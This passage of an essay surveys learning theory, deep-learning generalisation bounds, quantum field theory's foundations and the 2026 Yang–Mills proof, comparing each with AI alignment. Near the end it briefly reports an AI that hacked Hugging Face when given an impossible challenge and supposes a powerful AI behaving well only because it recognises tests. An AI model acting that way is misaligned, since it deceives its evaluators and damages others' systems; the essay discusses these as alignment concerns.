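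Lenat and Marcus hoped to have language models propose statements and Cyc check them. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about someone touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's language, its answer had the date, rather than the person, touching the object. Language models have since become good enough at formal languages to write long proofs that proof assistants can check. Combining a language model with a logical checker therefore works in mathematics, where the premises are exact, without Cyc's axioms.

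### Planners, solvers and databases

The program's by-products have been much more useful than its main product. An early one was Lisp, which McCarthy and Minsky described in a progress report of January 1960 as a programming language for building the advice taker that would "also be of more general use". Lisp remained the main language of AI research for decades, although nobody finished the advice taker.

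Automatic planning came from an attempt to avoid the frame problem. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described STRIPS, a planner for a robot called Shakey. For each action, the designer lists the facts it adds and the facts it deletes, and the program treats everything else as unchanged. Painting the red object blue deletes "the object is red" and adds "the object is blue". The designer needs no frame axioms. Engineers had this workable remedy twenty years before Reiter's logical solution. In 1999, software that made its own plans briefly controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft.

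A satisfiability solver takes a formula with yes-or-no variables and finds values that make it true, or shows that there are none. Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published a precursor of these solvers in 1960 as part of a method for proving theorems. Chip designers now use them to check circuits for errors, and AI researchers have used them for planning, by writing "there is a plan with ten steps" as a formula. Constraint solvers do similar work with quantities such as times and places. European computer makers responded to the Fifth Generation project by founding a research centre in Munich, where researchers combined constraint solving with logic programming. Companies later used the resulting software for scheduling.

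Logic has had its widest use in databases. A query for all customers in Leeds who have not paid is in effect a logical formula, and the database returns the customers who make it true. This use came mostly from Edgar Codd of IBM rather than from McCarthy's program. Codd took the idea from mathematical logic in 1970 to make large databases easier to manage. Database designers avoid the difficulties that defeated McCarthy's program because they decide in advance which facts the system will hold and what kinds of question it must answer.

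## Learning theory and deep learning: true guarantees that said little

The programs that learned common sense from text, instead of being given it as axioms, belong to a field that already had a mathematical theory. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began statistical learning theory in Moscow in the late 1960s. It describes when a program that does well on the examples it has seen will also do well on new ones. In a tutorial, Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi write that the theory aims to make ideas about learning more precise and to derive new or better algorithms. It achieved both for a time. But its best-known theorems guarantee nothing about how large neural networks will do on new examples, even though these networks often do well on them.

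### A guarantee for every distribution

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a shopper who judges mangoes by colour and softness. A classifier is a rule that labels every combination of colour and softness as good or bad, and the shopper picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the mangoes tasted so far. Its training error is the share of those mangoes it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new mango wrong, which is Wald's risk with a loss of 1 for each mistake. The generalisation gap is the difference between these two errors. The theory assumes that old and new mangoes come independently from the same probability distribution, but it assumes nothing about what that distribution is.

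The gap can be large if the shopper has too many classifiers to choose from. For example, a rule that memorises the good mangoes and calls all others bad has a training error of zero but is useless. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can label three points in all eight ways, unless the points lie in a row, but they cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. The VC dimension need not match the number of adjustable quantities. It is infinite for a sine wave, even if only the frequency can vary.

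Suppose a class has VC dimension d and the learner has n training examples. By one standard theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every classifier in the class is at most

√((d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n).

With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and d = 100, the first term in the numerator is about 791 and the second about 4, so the gap is at most 0.13. A classifier with a training error of 5 per cent would then have a true error of at most 18 per cent. The guarantee weakens quickly as d grows.

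| VC dimension | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 |
| 19,000 | 1.01 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the last guarantee rules nothing out. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) compares such a result to a promise that a network will misclassify fewer than 500 per cent of handwritten digits. Other versions of the theorem differ only in detail. The one in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives 0.18 for d = 100 and also requires d to be smaller than n.

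*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that the VC dimension of a common kind of network grows roughly as the number of weights, times the number of layers, times the logarithm of the number of weights. A network with over a million weights therefore has a VC dimension, d, above a million. No better formula can help, because the guarantee has to hold for every distribution. One such distribution consists of a million points that the network can label in any way, with the true labels set by coin tosses. A learner that saw 50,000 of those labels would learn nothing about the rest.

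### Support vector machines and boosting

*An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) describes the theory as purely theoretical until the 1990s, when it led to the support vector machine. If many boundaries separate two classes of points, this algorithm picks the one with the widest empty margin on either side. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, flat boundaries have a VC dimension of 10,001. But if all the points lie within a distance R of the centre and the boundary must keep a margin of m, the VC dimension is at most about R²/m², however many dimensions the space has. If R is ten times m, the limit is about 100. This explains how the machine can use thousands of measurements per example without merely memorising the examples.

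The theory reached practitioners along with the algorithm. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) begins with the VC dimension and then describes the machines. But one part of the design, Vapnik's "soft margin", which lets a few noisy points fall on the wrong side of the boundary, started as a heuristic that theorists justified afterwards.

Boosting began as theory in the late 1980s, when Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a method that does slightly better than guessing can always be turned into an accurate one. Robert Schapire proved that it can, and he and Yoav Freund later developed a practical algorithm, AdaBoost, which trains a series of simple rules, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong, and combines them by a weighted vote. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove that if each rule has a weighted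 error of ½ − γ, each round multiplies an upper limit on the training error by √(1 − 4γ²). For rules that are wrong 40 per cent of the time, this factor is about 0.98. After 339 rounds the limit is below one in a thousand, so a combined rule trained on 1,000 examples classifies all of them correctly.

These are successes by the standard of Bousquet and colleagues' second goal. Experiments with boosting also gave an early warning, because adding more rules often kept reducing the error on new examples after the training error had reached zero, when a more complicated classifier should have begun to do worse.

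### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) presented the best-known evidence against the classical explanation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They first used the real labels, then trained the same networks on random labels. The results below are for training without regularisation (any device for discouraging complicated solutions).

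| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | real | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, although their test accuracy was no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on about a million images with random labels from 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings as for the true labels, and training took only a little longer.

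A VC bound depends on the class of networks and the number of examples, but not on the labels. On random labels, Inception's gap between training and test accuracy was about 90 percentage points, so any valid VC bound must allow a gap at least that large. The same bound applies to the real labels, where the gap was only 14 points. This argument does not require calculating the VC dimension. It also rebuts the suggestion that training reaches only a small, simple part of what a network could represent. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a network limited to a simple part would have failed to fit the random labels.

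Regularisation did not explain the results either. Turning on two common forms of it raised Inception's test accuracy on real labels only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) adds that the VC bound is the best possible among bounds that ignore both the data and the training algorithm, so an explanation has to use at least one of them. The data can matter even when the labels are random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training a network on random labels can help it learn another task afterwards, though it can also hinder it.

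### Why narrower bounds also failed

In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed that an obvious repair, bounding the gap only for networks that training is likely to produce, can fail too. In one of their examples, each input has a short part that determines its label and a very long part that is noise. A trained classifier learns the useful part but also memorises the noise in its training examples. This does little harm on new inputs, because their noise is unrelated to what it memorised.

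Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a data set just as probable as the original, but the memorised noise now counts against the correct label every time, so the classifier gets every example wrong. A uniform bound must be at least as large as the difference between true and measured error on any typical data set, including this one. It must therefore be close to 1, although the classifier's real generalisation gap is close to zero.

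Other researchers looked for a measure that would at least rank networks correctly by the gap between their training and test error. Yiding Jiang and colleagues (2020) trained thousands of networks while varying settings such as width and depth, then compared about 40 complexity measures with the observed gaps. Several measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some tended to rank the networks backwards. The better ones measured how far the weights could move before the training error rose. These correlations, found across one family of networks, were useful evidence about where to look but did not provide a guarantee.

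Double descent contradicted the textbook picture more directly. Classical statistics predicts that as a model grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises when the model begins to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that in neural networks and several other methods, the error often falls again once the model is large enough to fit the training data perfectly.

Linear regression shows how this happens. Suppose an analyst fits 100 noisy measurements with randomly generated features, choosing the solution with the smallest weights if several fit perfectly. With 50 features, the noise adds about its own variance to the average squared error on new data. With 90 features it adds ten times as much, and with 110 about eleven times. With 1,000 features it adds only a ninth as much. Near 100 features, passing through every noisy point requires extreme weights. With many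 more features, the smallest-weight solution can spread the noise thinly across them. The fit may still miss some of the real pattern, so a bigger model is not always better.

### Counting bits instead of classifiers

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces double descent back to at least 1989 and argues that older theory explains most of these results. The mistake, in his view, was to penalise a network for everything it could represent. One can instead give each classifier a prior weight P before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error is then at most the training error plus

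√((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

If P is 2^(−L), where L is the classifier's length in bits, a weighting much like the one AIXI gives programs, then the penalty depends on how far the trained network can be compressed. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 8,000 bits has a penalty of about 0.24. Storing Inception's weights at 32 bits each would take about 53 million bits and give a penalty of 19, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A network that has memorised random labels will not compress much, so this bound can distinguish it from the network trained on true labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

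Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy had shown in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) that such bounds could be useful for real networks. They replaced a trained network with a distribution over nearby networks and adjusted the distribution to give the smallest bound. Weights that can vary widely without causing mistakes need little information to describe. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the resulting bounds were below 1 and held with probability 0.965. For random labels the bound was vacuous, as it should be. Wilson cites a later result for a network with millions of weights, which limits its error on CIFAR-10 to 16.6 per cent with at least 95 per cent probability.

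That is a respectable guarantee, but an engineer can get a better one from the test set. With 10,000 test images not used in training, the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error, with 95 per cent confidence. This calculation treats the network as a single fixed classifier and requires no theory of how it learned. So the compression bounds are mainly useful as explanations.

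Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that these bounds fully explain the success of deep learning. A bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen code, and another code could give the same networks long ones. Wilson answers that both networks and real data favour patterns with short descriptions, but this is an assumption about the world that does not follow from the theorem. He also acknowledges that nobody knows exactly why larger networks seem to favour compressible solutions more strongly. His argument refutes the claim that older theory rules out what deep learning does, but it does not explain why training finds such compressible networks.

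Language models are a harder test. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) still calls useful bounds for them "notoriously difficult" and derives bounds for the prompts instead of the models. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the internal features a model uses, not its weights. For GPT-2 Small, guessing at random among all possible next tokens (words or parts of words) gives a loss of 15.62 bits. With 200,000 calibration samples, the method guarantees a loss of at most 14.84 bits, while the measured loss is 7.37. The guaranteed loss is equivalent to guessing among about 29,000 equally likely tokens, and the measured loss to guessing among 165. With 32,000 samples, the bound rises to 20.11, which is worse than random guessing and so guarantees nothing useful. The larger Gemma-2B does better, with a bound of 13.60 against 17.97 for guessing.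 Work on such bounds continues, including in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which covers models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives another reason why a network can be simpler than its number of weights suggests. Many different settings of a neural network's weights compute the same function. Standard statistical formulas assume this does not happen, so they overestimate the network's complexity.

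Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If its loss is a² + b², only the setting a = b = 0 is perfect, and lowering the maximum acceptable loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the area of acceptable settings by a factor of 100. If its loss is instead a²b², every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect, and the same change shrinks the acceptable area by a factor of only about six.

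The learning coefficient, λ, describes how fast this region shrinks. In an ordinary model, it is half the number of weights, which is 1 in the first example. It is ½ in the second. Watanabe proved that for a Bayesian learner with a lot of data, the penalty for complexity is roughly λ times the logarithm of the number of data points. A Bayesian learner may therefore prefer a less accurate region of weights with a low λ at first, then switch to a more accurate one once it has seen more data.

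Jesse Hoogland and other alignment researchers have used this idea to look for sudden changes in what a network learns during training. Their approach, which they call developmental interpretability, is a promising way to connect theory to measurements inside a network. But Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian learning with ever more data, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Experiments are needed to determine how closely the two agree.

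### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues are more optimistic in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026). They argue that a theory is emerging that resembles physics more than classical learning theory. This theory, which they call learning mechanics, aims to predict the average behaviour of networks during training instead of giving worst-case guarantees. They hope it will eventually provide foundations for AI safety.

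One of their examples concerns the learning rate, η, which sets the size of each step in gradient descent. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If c exceeds 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is a curvature of 20. In experiments that use the full training set at every step, the sharpest curvature typically rises until it reaches this limit and then stays close to it. Theorists have since explained that training does not diverge because the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions.

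Other regularities still lack an explanation. A language model's loss falls predictably as its size, data and computing power increase, but no theory can reliably predict how steeply. Simon and colleagues also concede that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and make little use of theory in their daily work. Their evidence is stronger for the claim that parts of a theory exist than for the prediction in their title.

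### Settings that carry over from small networks

In at least one clear case, theory changed how people train large networks. The best learning rate for a small network is usually too high for a wide one, and engineers cannot afford to train a very large network many times to find a better value.

The reason is how each neuron adds up the signals from the layer before it. At the start of training the weights are random, so the signals partly cancel and their sum grows only as the square root of the layer's width. But a training step changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up in proportion to the width. If the width doubles and the learning rate stays the same, each step changes the neuron's input about twice as much.

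The maximal update parametrisation, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, corrects for this. Engineers usually apply it by dividing the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width and rescaling the initial weights and the output to match. If 0.01 works best for a network with layers 256 neurons wide, a network 32 times as wide, with 8,192 neurons per layer, should use 0.01/32, or about 0.0003. In 2022 Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model.

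The rule came from studying networks of infinite width, although no real network is infinitely wide. Theorists had first studied a different infinite-width limit that was easier to solve, but in that limit the network's internal representations hardly change during training, so it misses much of what makes deep learning work. Yang and Hu found a limit in which the representations do change. It relies on the same false assumption but keeps the behaviour that engineers cared about.

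*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls the method a notable achievement of modern deep learning theory. Its use has spread beyond AI companies. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), particle physicists adopt it because tuning each network size separately would be impractical. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that large-scale tests confirm the method works, although it is sensitive to some details of network design.

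The approach also has limits. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends it to other dimensions, but finds that the best settings for a short training run do not carry over to a longer one without further adjustment. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that recent work finds the benefit mostly early in training unless engineers also adjust weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. The mathematics is also incomplete. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths to a 2026 paper that covers only linear networks and appeared several years after engineers began relying on the rule.

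### Was the worst case the wrong question?

The VC theorems, which no experiment has refuted, establish that a learner has a guarantee for every distribution exactly when its class of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, and that the guarantee needs more examples as this dimension grows. A network may lack such a guarantee and still do well on photographs, because photographs are very different from the worst distribution a mathematician could construct. Worst-case analysis was therefore the wrong way to explain why deep learning works.

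But the theory's users also made the mistake of treating the absence of a guarantee as a prediction of failure. Textbooks warned that a model with no training error would typically do badly on new data, which the theorems do not imply. Engineers who built larger and larger networks were right to ignore the warning. They learned this from test sets, without waiting for a better theorem.

Alignment researchers cannot ignore the worst case, because a low average error does not rule out a single mistake that could do irreversible harm. All the bounds discussed here also assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. A highly capable system will meet situations unlike those in its training, and may create them itself, so even a tight bound of this kind would not cover the failures that worry Soares and Fallenstein most.

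A guarantee for such a system needs assumptions narrow enough to exclude irrelevant worst cases but broad enough to cover the situations the system will encounter. Learning theorists made progress on excluding irrelevant worst cases by studying the networks that engineers train in practice. Soares and Fallenstein had no comparable agents to study in 2014, but researchers now have them.

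## Quantum field theory: accurate prediction without rigorous foundations

Like engineers who built deep networks without a theory that explained why they worked, physicists relied on quantum field theory for decades without a proof that its realistic versions exist mathematically. It still produced some of the most accurate predictions in science. A theory has predictive success if its calculated values agree with measurements, and it is rigorous if its terms have exact definitions and its results follow by proof. Quantum field theory long had predictive success without rigor, unlike AIXI, which is rigorous but predicts no measurements.

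### Infinities and renormalisation

In quantum field theory, every kind of particle is a disturbance in a field that fills space. Physicists usually want to calculate the probability of a particular outcome when particles collide. They can rarely solve the equations exactly, so they start with particles that do not interact and add corrections. Each correction is a sum of Feynman diagrams, which are pictures of particles emitting and absorbing others, and each diagram stands for an integral. For electrons and light, successive corrections shrink quickly because each contains a higher power of α, the fine-structure constant, which is about 1/137.

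The infinities come from diagrams with closed loops. The particles in a loop can have any energy, so the integral adds up contributions from all energies, however high. Many of these integrals grow without bound, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does.

Renormalisation removes the infinities. In a simplified example, the strength of a collision at energy E is g − g² ln(Λ/E), where g is a constant in the equations and Λ is the highest energy included in the calculation.

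1. Physicists stop the integral at Λ, so the answer is finite but depends on Λ.
2. They measure the strength at one energy. Suppose it is 0.1 at an energy of 1.
3. For each Λ, they choose g so that the formula gives 0.1 at that energy.
4. They use the same g to predict the strength at an energy of 10. The formula gives g² ln 10 more than before, which is about 0.1² × 2.3, so the prediction is 0.123.

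Replacing g by 0.1 in the last step causes an error no larger than the next correction. The prediction no longer contains Λ, so Λ can be arbitrarily large. In the theory of electrons and light, measuring the electron's mass and charge is enough to remove every infinity.

Paul Dirac, one of the theory's founders, never accepted this procedure. In the 1970s Kenneth Wilson gave it a better justification, explaining that physics at very high energies affects ordinary experiments almost entirely through a few numbers, such as a particle's mass and charge. Physicists can measure those numbers and treat Λ as the energy above which they do not trust the theory.

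### The electron's magnetic moment

An electron behaves like a tiny magnet, slightly stronger than Dirac's 1928 equation predicts. Physicists call the fractional excess the anomalous magnetic moment. Julian Schwinger calculated the first correction, α/2π, in 1948, where α is the fine-structure constant. The totals below use 1/α = 137.035999084.

| Highest power of α | New diagrams | Total so far |
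|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.001161409733 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.001159637428 |
| 3 | 72 | 0.001159652232 |
| 4 | 891 | 0.001159652176 |
| 5 | 12,672 | 0.001159652177 |

Heavier particles add about 0.000000000004, for a total of 0.001159652181. *Calculation of the total 10-th order QED contribution* (2024) gives the measured value as 0.00115965218059, with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits. The calculated and measured values agree to twelve decimal places.

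The exact comparison depends on α, and the two best measurements of α disagree. The measurement using caesium atoms gives a prediction of about 0.0011596521816, and the one using rubidium gives about 0.0011596521802. The measured value lies between the two predictions, within about one part in a billion of either. Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment*, call this comparison one of the most stringent tests of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles.

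The series of corrections still does not define the theory. Freeman Dyson argued in 1952 that the series has no finite sum. If it had one for a small positive α, it would also have one for a small negative α, but with a negative α, like charges would attract and empty space would be unstable. The terms must eventually start to grow, and physicists stop calculating them long before that happens.

### Axioms for fields

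Hilbert had asked for axioms for physics in 1900, on the same list as his request for a consistency proof. In the 1950s Arthur Wightman stated what any quantum field theory should satisfy. In simplified form:

1. The possible states obey quantum mechanics, and the symmetries of special relativity apply to them.
2. No state has negative energy, and exactly one state, the vacuum, is the same everywhere and for every observer in steady motion.
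3. A field has a well-defined value only as an average over a region, not at a point.
4. If no light signal can pass between two regions, measurements in one do not affect measurements in the other.

Rudolf Haag and Daniel Kastler published a more abstract version in 1964. They assigned each region of space-time an algebra, which is a collection of measurable quantities that one can add and multiply. Each region's algebra contains the algebras of the smaller regions inside it.

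Haag had already found a flaw in the usual method of calculation. Physicists begin with the states of free particles, which do not interact, and assume that the interacting states are the same ones in a different arrangement. Haag's theorem of 1955 shows that any field satisfying this assumption, along with conditions like Wightman's, is free. This is because an interaction changes the vacuum slightly in every region of space. If the overlap between the old and new vacuums is 0.99 in each region, it falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, over 1,000 independent regions. Over infinite space it is zero, and the interacting states cannot be a rearrangement of the free ones.

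Taken literally, the standard calculation therefore starts from an assumption that rules out what it is meant to describe. Physicists avoid the theorem by calculating in a finite volume with a maximum energy and removing both limits only from the final numbers. Haag and David Ruelle later gave an exact account of collisions without the faulty assumption, but particle physicists kept calculating as before.

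The axiomatic program did produce important theorems. The spin-statistics theorem explains why photons can share a state and electrons cannot. This restriction on electrons gives atoms their structure. The CPT theorem establishes that physical laws stay the same if one swaps particles with antiparticles, mirrors space and reverses time all at once, so a particle and its antiparticle must have exactly the same mass. Wolfgang Pauli and others had proved versions of both theorems before Wightman's axioms, but the axioms showed how few assumptions the proofs need. The algebraic methods also became useful elsewhere. Haag and two colleagues used them in 1967 to define thermal equilibrium in infinitely large systems, and physicists use them to study fields near black holes, where there is no unique vacuum.

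### Models in two, three and four dimensions

Axioms are of little use if nothing interesting satisfies them. The free field, which has no interactions, satisfies them, and *Formalization of QFT* describes a Lean proof of this in four dimensions. Constructive field theorists tried to build interacting fields that also satisfy the axioms. Around 1970 James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe succeeded with the simplest kind, called φ⁴, in two dimensions (one of space and one of time), and by the mid-1970s they and others had extended the work to three.

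The usual way to build φ⁴ theory is to define the field on a grid of points and then shrink the spacing to zero. In 2021 Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved that this fails in four dimensions, where every such limit is a free field, with no interaction. The interaction depends on how often certain random paths cross. In two or three dimensions they cross often enough for the interaction to survive, but in four dimensions crossings become too rare as the grid gets finer.

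The Higgs field, which gives other elementary particles their masses, has an interaction of this type. Taken alone, the field probably has no exact version except a free one. Physicists can still predict what happens in an accelerator because they never need the spacing to be zero.

### The Yang–Mills proof of 2026

In 1954 Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed the kind of theory that now describes every known force except gravity. In the version for the strong force, which holds protons together, the particles that carry the force also act on one another. David Gross and others discovered in 1973 that this force weakens at short distances, which made a limit with zero spacing more plausible than for φ⁴.

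In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof that such theories exist in four dimensions and have a mass gap (a lightest particle with mass above zero). By 2008, physicists had calculated the proton's mass to within a few per cent without such a proof, by simulating the theory on a grid. The physics blogger 4gravitons (2026), in *Yang-Mills Exists*, recalls that researchers considered the existence problem too difficult and not urgent enough to build a career on.

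On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved existence. Gross chaired a committee, which included Jaffe, to examine the result. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from KITP, the physics institute in Santa Barbara where Gross works, describes the existence proof as part of a wider result on the full theory of the strong force and on completions of the Standard Model.

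Lean had checked the proof, so the committee examined the definitions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, compared them with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. In a later statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem had at first been slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so they devised stronger tests, which the construction passed. They also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit earlier work it relied on. They wrote that for such problems the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Anyone who offers a formal proof that an AI system is safe will have to answer the same question.

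The committee has released the rest of OpenAI's material but has not yet assessed it. The mass gap remains unproved, as Antipov (2026) notes in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, so nobody has won the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules require both a correct proof and broad acceptance based on understanding (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026).

The program has therefore reached part of its stated goal, half a century after physicists began to rely on the theory of the strong force. It has had little effect on practice, although 4gravitons suggests rigorous proof could be useful in disputed cases where the usual approximations would not persuade sceptics.

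### Fraser and Wallace

Philosophers who want to know what quantum field theory implies about the world have to choose which version to study. David Wallace's *In Defence of Naiveté* (2006) defends the version physicists use, which includes a maximum energy. That limit makes the theory mathematically well behaved, and experiments support this version. Wallace objected that the axiomatic version had no realistic model and so no evidence in its favour. He also expected gravity to change the physics at very short distances, so a theory that is exact at every distance would not describe our world.

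Doreen Fraser replied in 2009 that quantum field theory is an attempt to combine quantum mechanics with special relativity, and that only the axiomatic version respects both, because a grid or a highest energy abandons relativity at short distances. She also used Wilson's work against Wallace, arguing that if experiments are insensitive to what happens at short distances, their success is no evidence that the physicists' version describes those distances correctly.

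The 2026 proof weakens Wallace's objection that there were no realistic models, though pure Yang–Mills theory contains no quarks and the committee has not yet assessed the wider result. The proof does not affect his point about gravity. Fraser's argument about short distances is also sound, but Wallace can accept it because he claims only that the theory is approximately true at the distances physicists have tested. That is enough for someone who wants reliable predictions, but Fraser's version is better for asking whether the principles of quantum mechanics and relativity are compatible.

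### Calculus and the delta function

Calculus was also in use before it had rigorous foundations. To find how fast x² grows, Isaac Newton increased x by a small amount o. The square then grows by 2xo + o², and dividing by o gives 2x + o. Newton dropped the remaining o and got 2x. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley mocked such quantities as "ghosts of departed quantities", objecting that o has to be nonzero when one divides by it but zero when one drops it.

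Calculus gave accurate results even though Berkeley's objection to it was sound. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut used it to predict when Halley's comet would pass closest to the Sun, and he was wrong by only about a month. Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Karl Weierstrass supplied exact definitions in the nineteenth century. On Weierstrass's definition, the rate of change of x² is 2x because 2x + o stays within any chosen distance of 2x as long as o, the change in x, is small enough, so o never has to be both zero and nonzero.

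Mathematicians needed the definitions by then because their intuitions had begun to fail. Cauchy stated in 1821 that a convergent sum of continuous functions is continuous, but Niels Henrik Abel pointed out an exception five years later. The series sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − … equals x/2 until x reaches π, where it jumps. The late foundations helped mathematicians with such problems, but astronomers had managed without them.

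Dirac's delta function was made rigorous sooner. Dirac introduced it in the 1920s as a function that is zero everywhere except at one point but has a total area of 1. No ordinary function has these properties. Dirac used it mainly inside integrals, where multiplying any smooth function by it picks out that function's value at the point. In the 1940s Laurent Schwartz defined the delta by this use, as a rule that takes a smooth function and returns its value at the point. This definition doesn't require the delta itself to have a value at any point.

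Schwartz's theory also showed where the informal method fails. Distributions can be added, but in general they cannot be multiplied, so the square of the delta function has no meaning. Quantum fields are objects of the same type, which is why Wightman averaged them over regions. Physicists' equations multiply fields at a single point, and the infinities are one result. Here the rigorous theory did clear up a confusion, although physicists had been renormalising successfully before anyone explained the infinities this way.

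### Correction by experiment

Physicists could manage without rigorous foundations because measurements exposed their mistakes. In 1950 Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll published the second correction to the electron's magnetic moment with a coefficient of −2.97, and the result fitted the measurements of the time. A better measurement in 1956 disagreed with it, and the next year André Petermann and Charles Sommerfield found the right coefficient, −0.328. The error was a slip in a long calculation, which Wightman's axioms would not have revealed.

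A more recent mistake was too small for measurement to catch. Two teams had calculated the largest part of the fifth correction and got coefficients of 7.60 and 6.83, a difference that changes the prediction by less than half the uncertainty of the best measurement. Aoyama and colleagues, who had the higher figure, divided the calculation into 389 parts and found no clear disagreement between the two results in any of them. But 98 parts contained small errors, mostly in the same direction. Redoing those parts took about 32 million hours of processor time and lowered the coefficient to 6.80. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025), a review of the same effect in a heavier particle, adopted the corrected figure. Physicists could therefore find errors either by measurement or by comparing independent calculations, and neither error did any harm while they looked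 for it.

Alignment researchers disagree about whether they will have the chance to correct their mistakes as physicists did. In 2022 Yudkowsky repeated MIRI's argument that the designers of a sufficiently powerful AI system would get no second attempt. Such a system might also behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests, a problem physicists do not face when they measure an electron's magnetism. If Yudkowsky is right, the success of quantum field theory is no reason to do without foundations in alignment, because the correction that made up for their absence in physics would come too late.

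In a reply the same year, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was combining two claims. He agreed with the first, that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but not with the second, that researchers can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers already have some failures to study. 4gravitons mentions an AI that hacked the website Hugging Face after someone gave it an impossible hacking challenge. On Christiano's view, alignment can resemble physics as long as failures like this appear in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe.

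The disagreement is about whether failures in weaker AI systems resemble those in stronger ones. Wilson's account of renormalisation is a reason not to assume they do. It explains why physicists can predict ordinary experiments without knowing what happens at very high energies, but for the same reason they can learn little about high energies from those experiments. Tests of weak AI systems might be equally uninformative about powerful ones, though nobody has shown that they are.

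Even if Yudkowsky is right about experiments, an axiomatic theory might not arrive in time. Field theorists had both sets of axioms by 1964, and by the 1970s they knew from experiments which forces to describe. But they had no proof that a realistic theory of any of those forces existed until 2026, when AI produced a proof.

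## Information theory: a definition that guided engineers

Like physicists, communication engineers made progress without rigorous foundations, building telegraphs, telephones, radio and television. Then Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined a measure of information and proved how fast any channel can carry it reliably. Engineers still judge their designs against this limit, which makes the paper the clearest success to compare with the other cases.

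### Noise before 1948

Engineers fought noise either by making the signal more powerful or by repeating the message (Guizzo, *The Essential Message*, 2003). The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed in 1858 after 28 days, and Nautilus' *How Information Got Re-Invented* (2017) quotes some of its operators' last messages, including "Repeat, please" and "Send slower".

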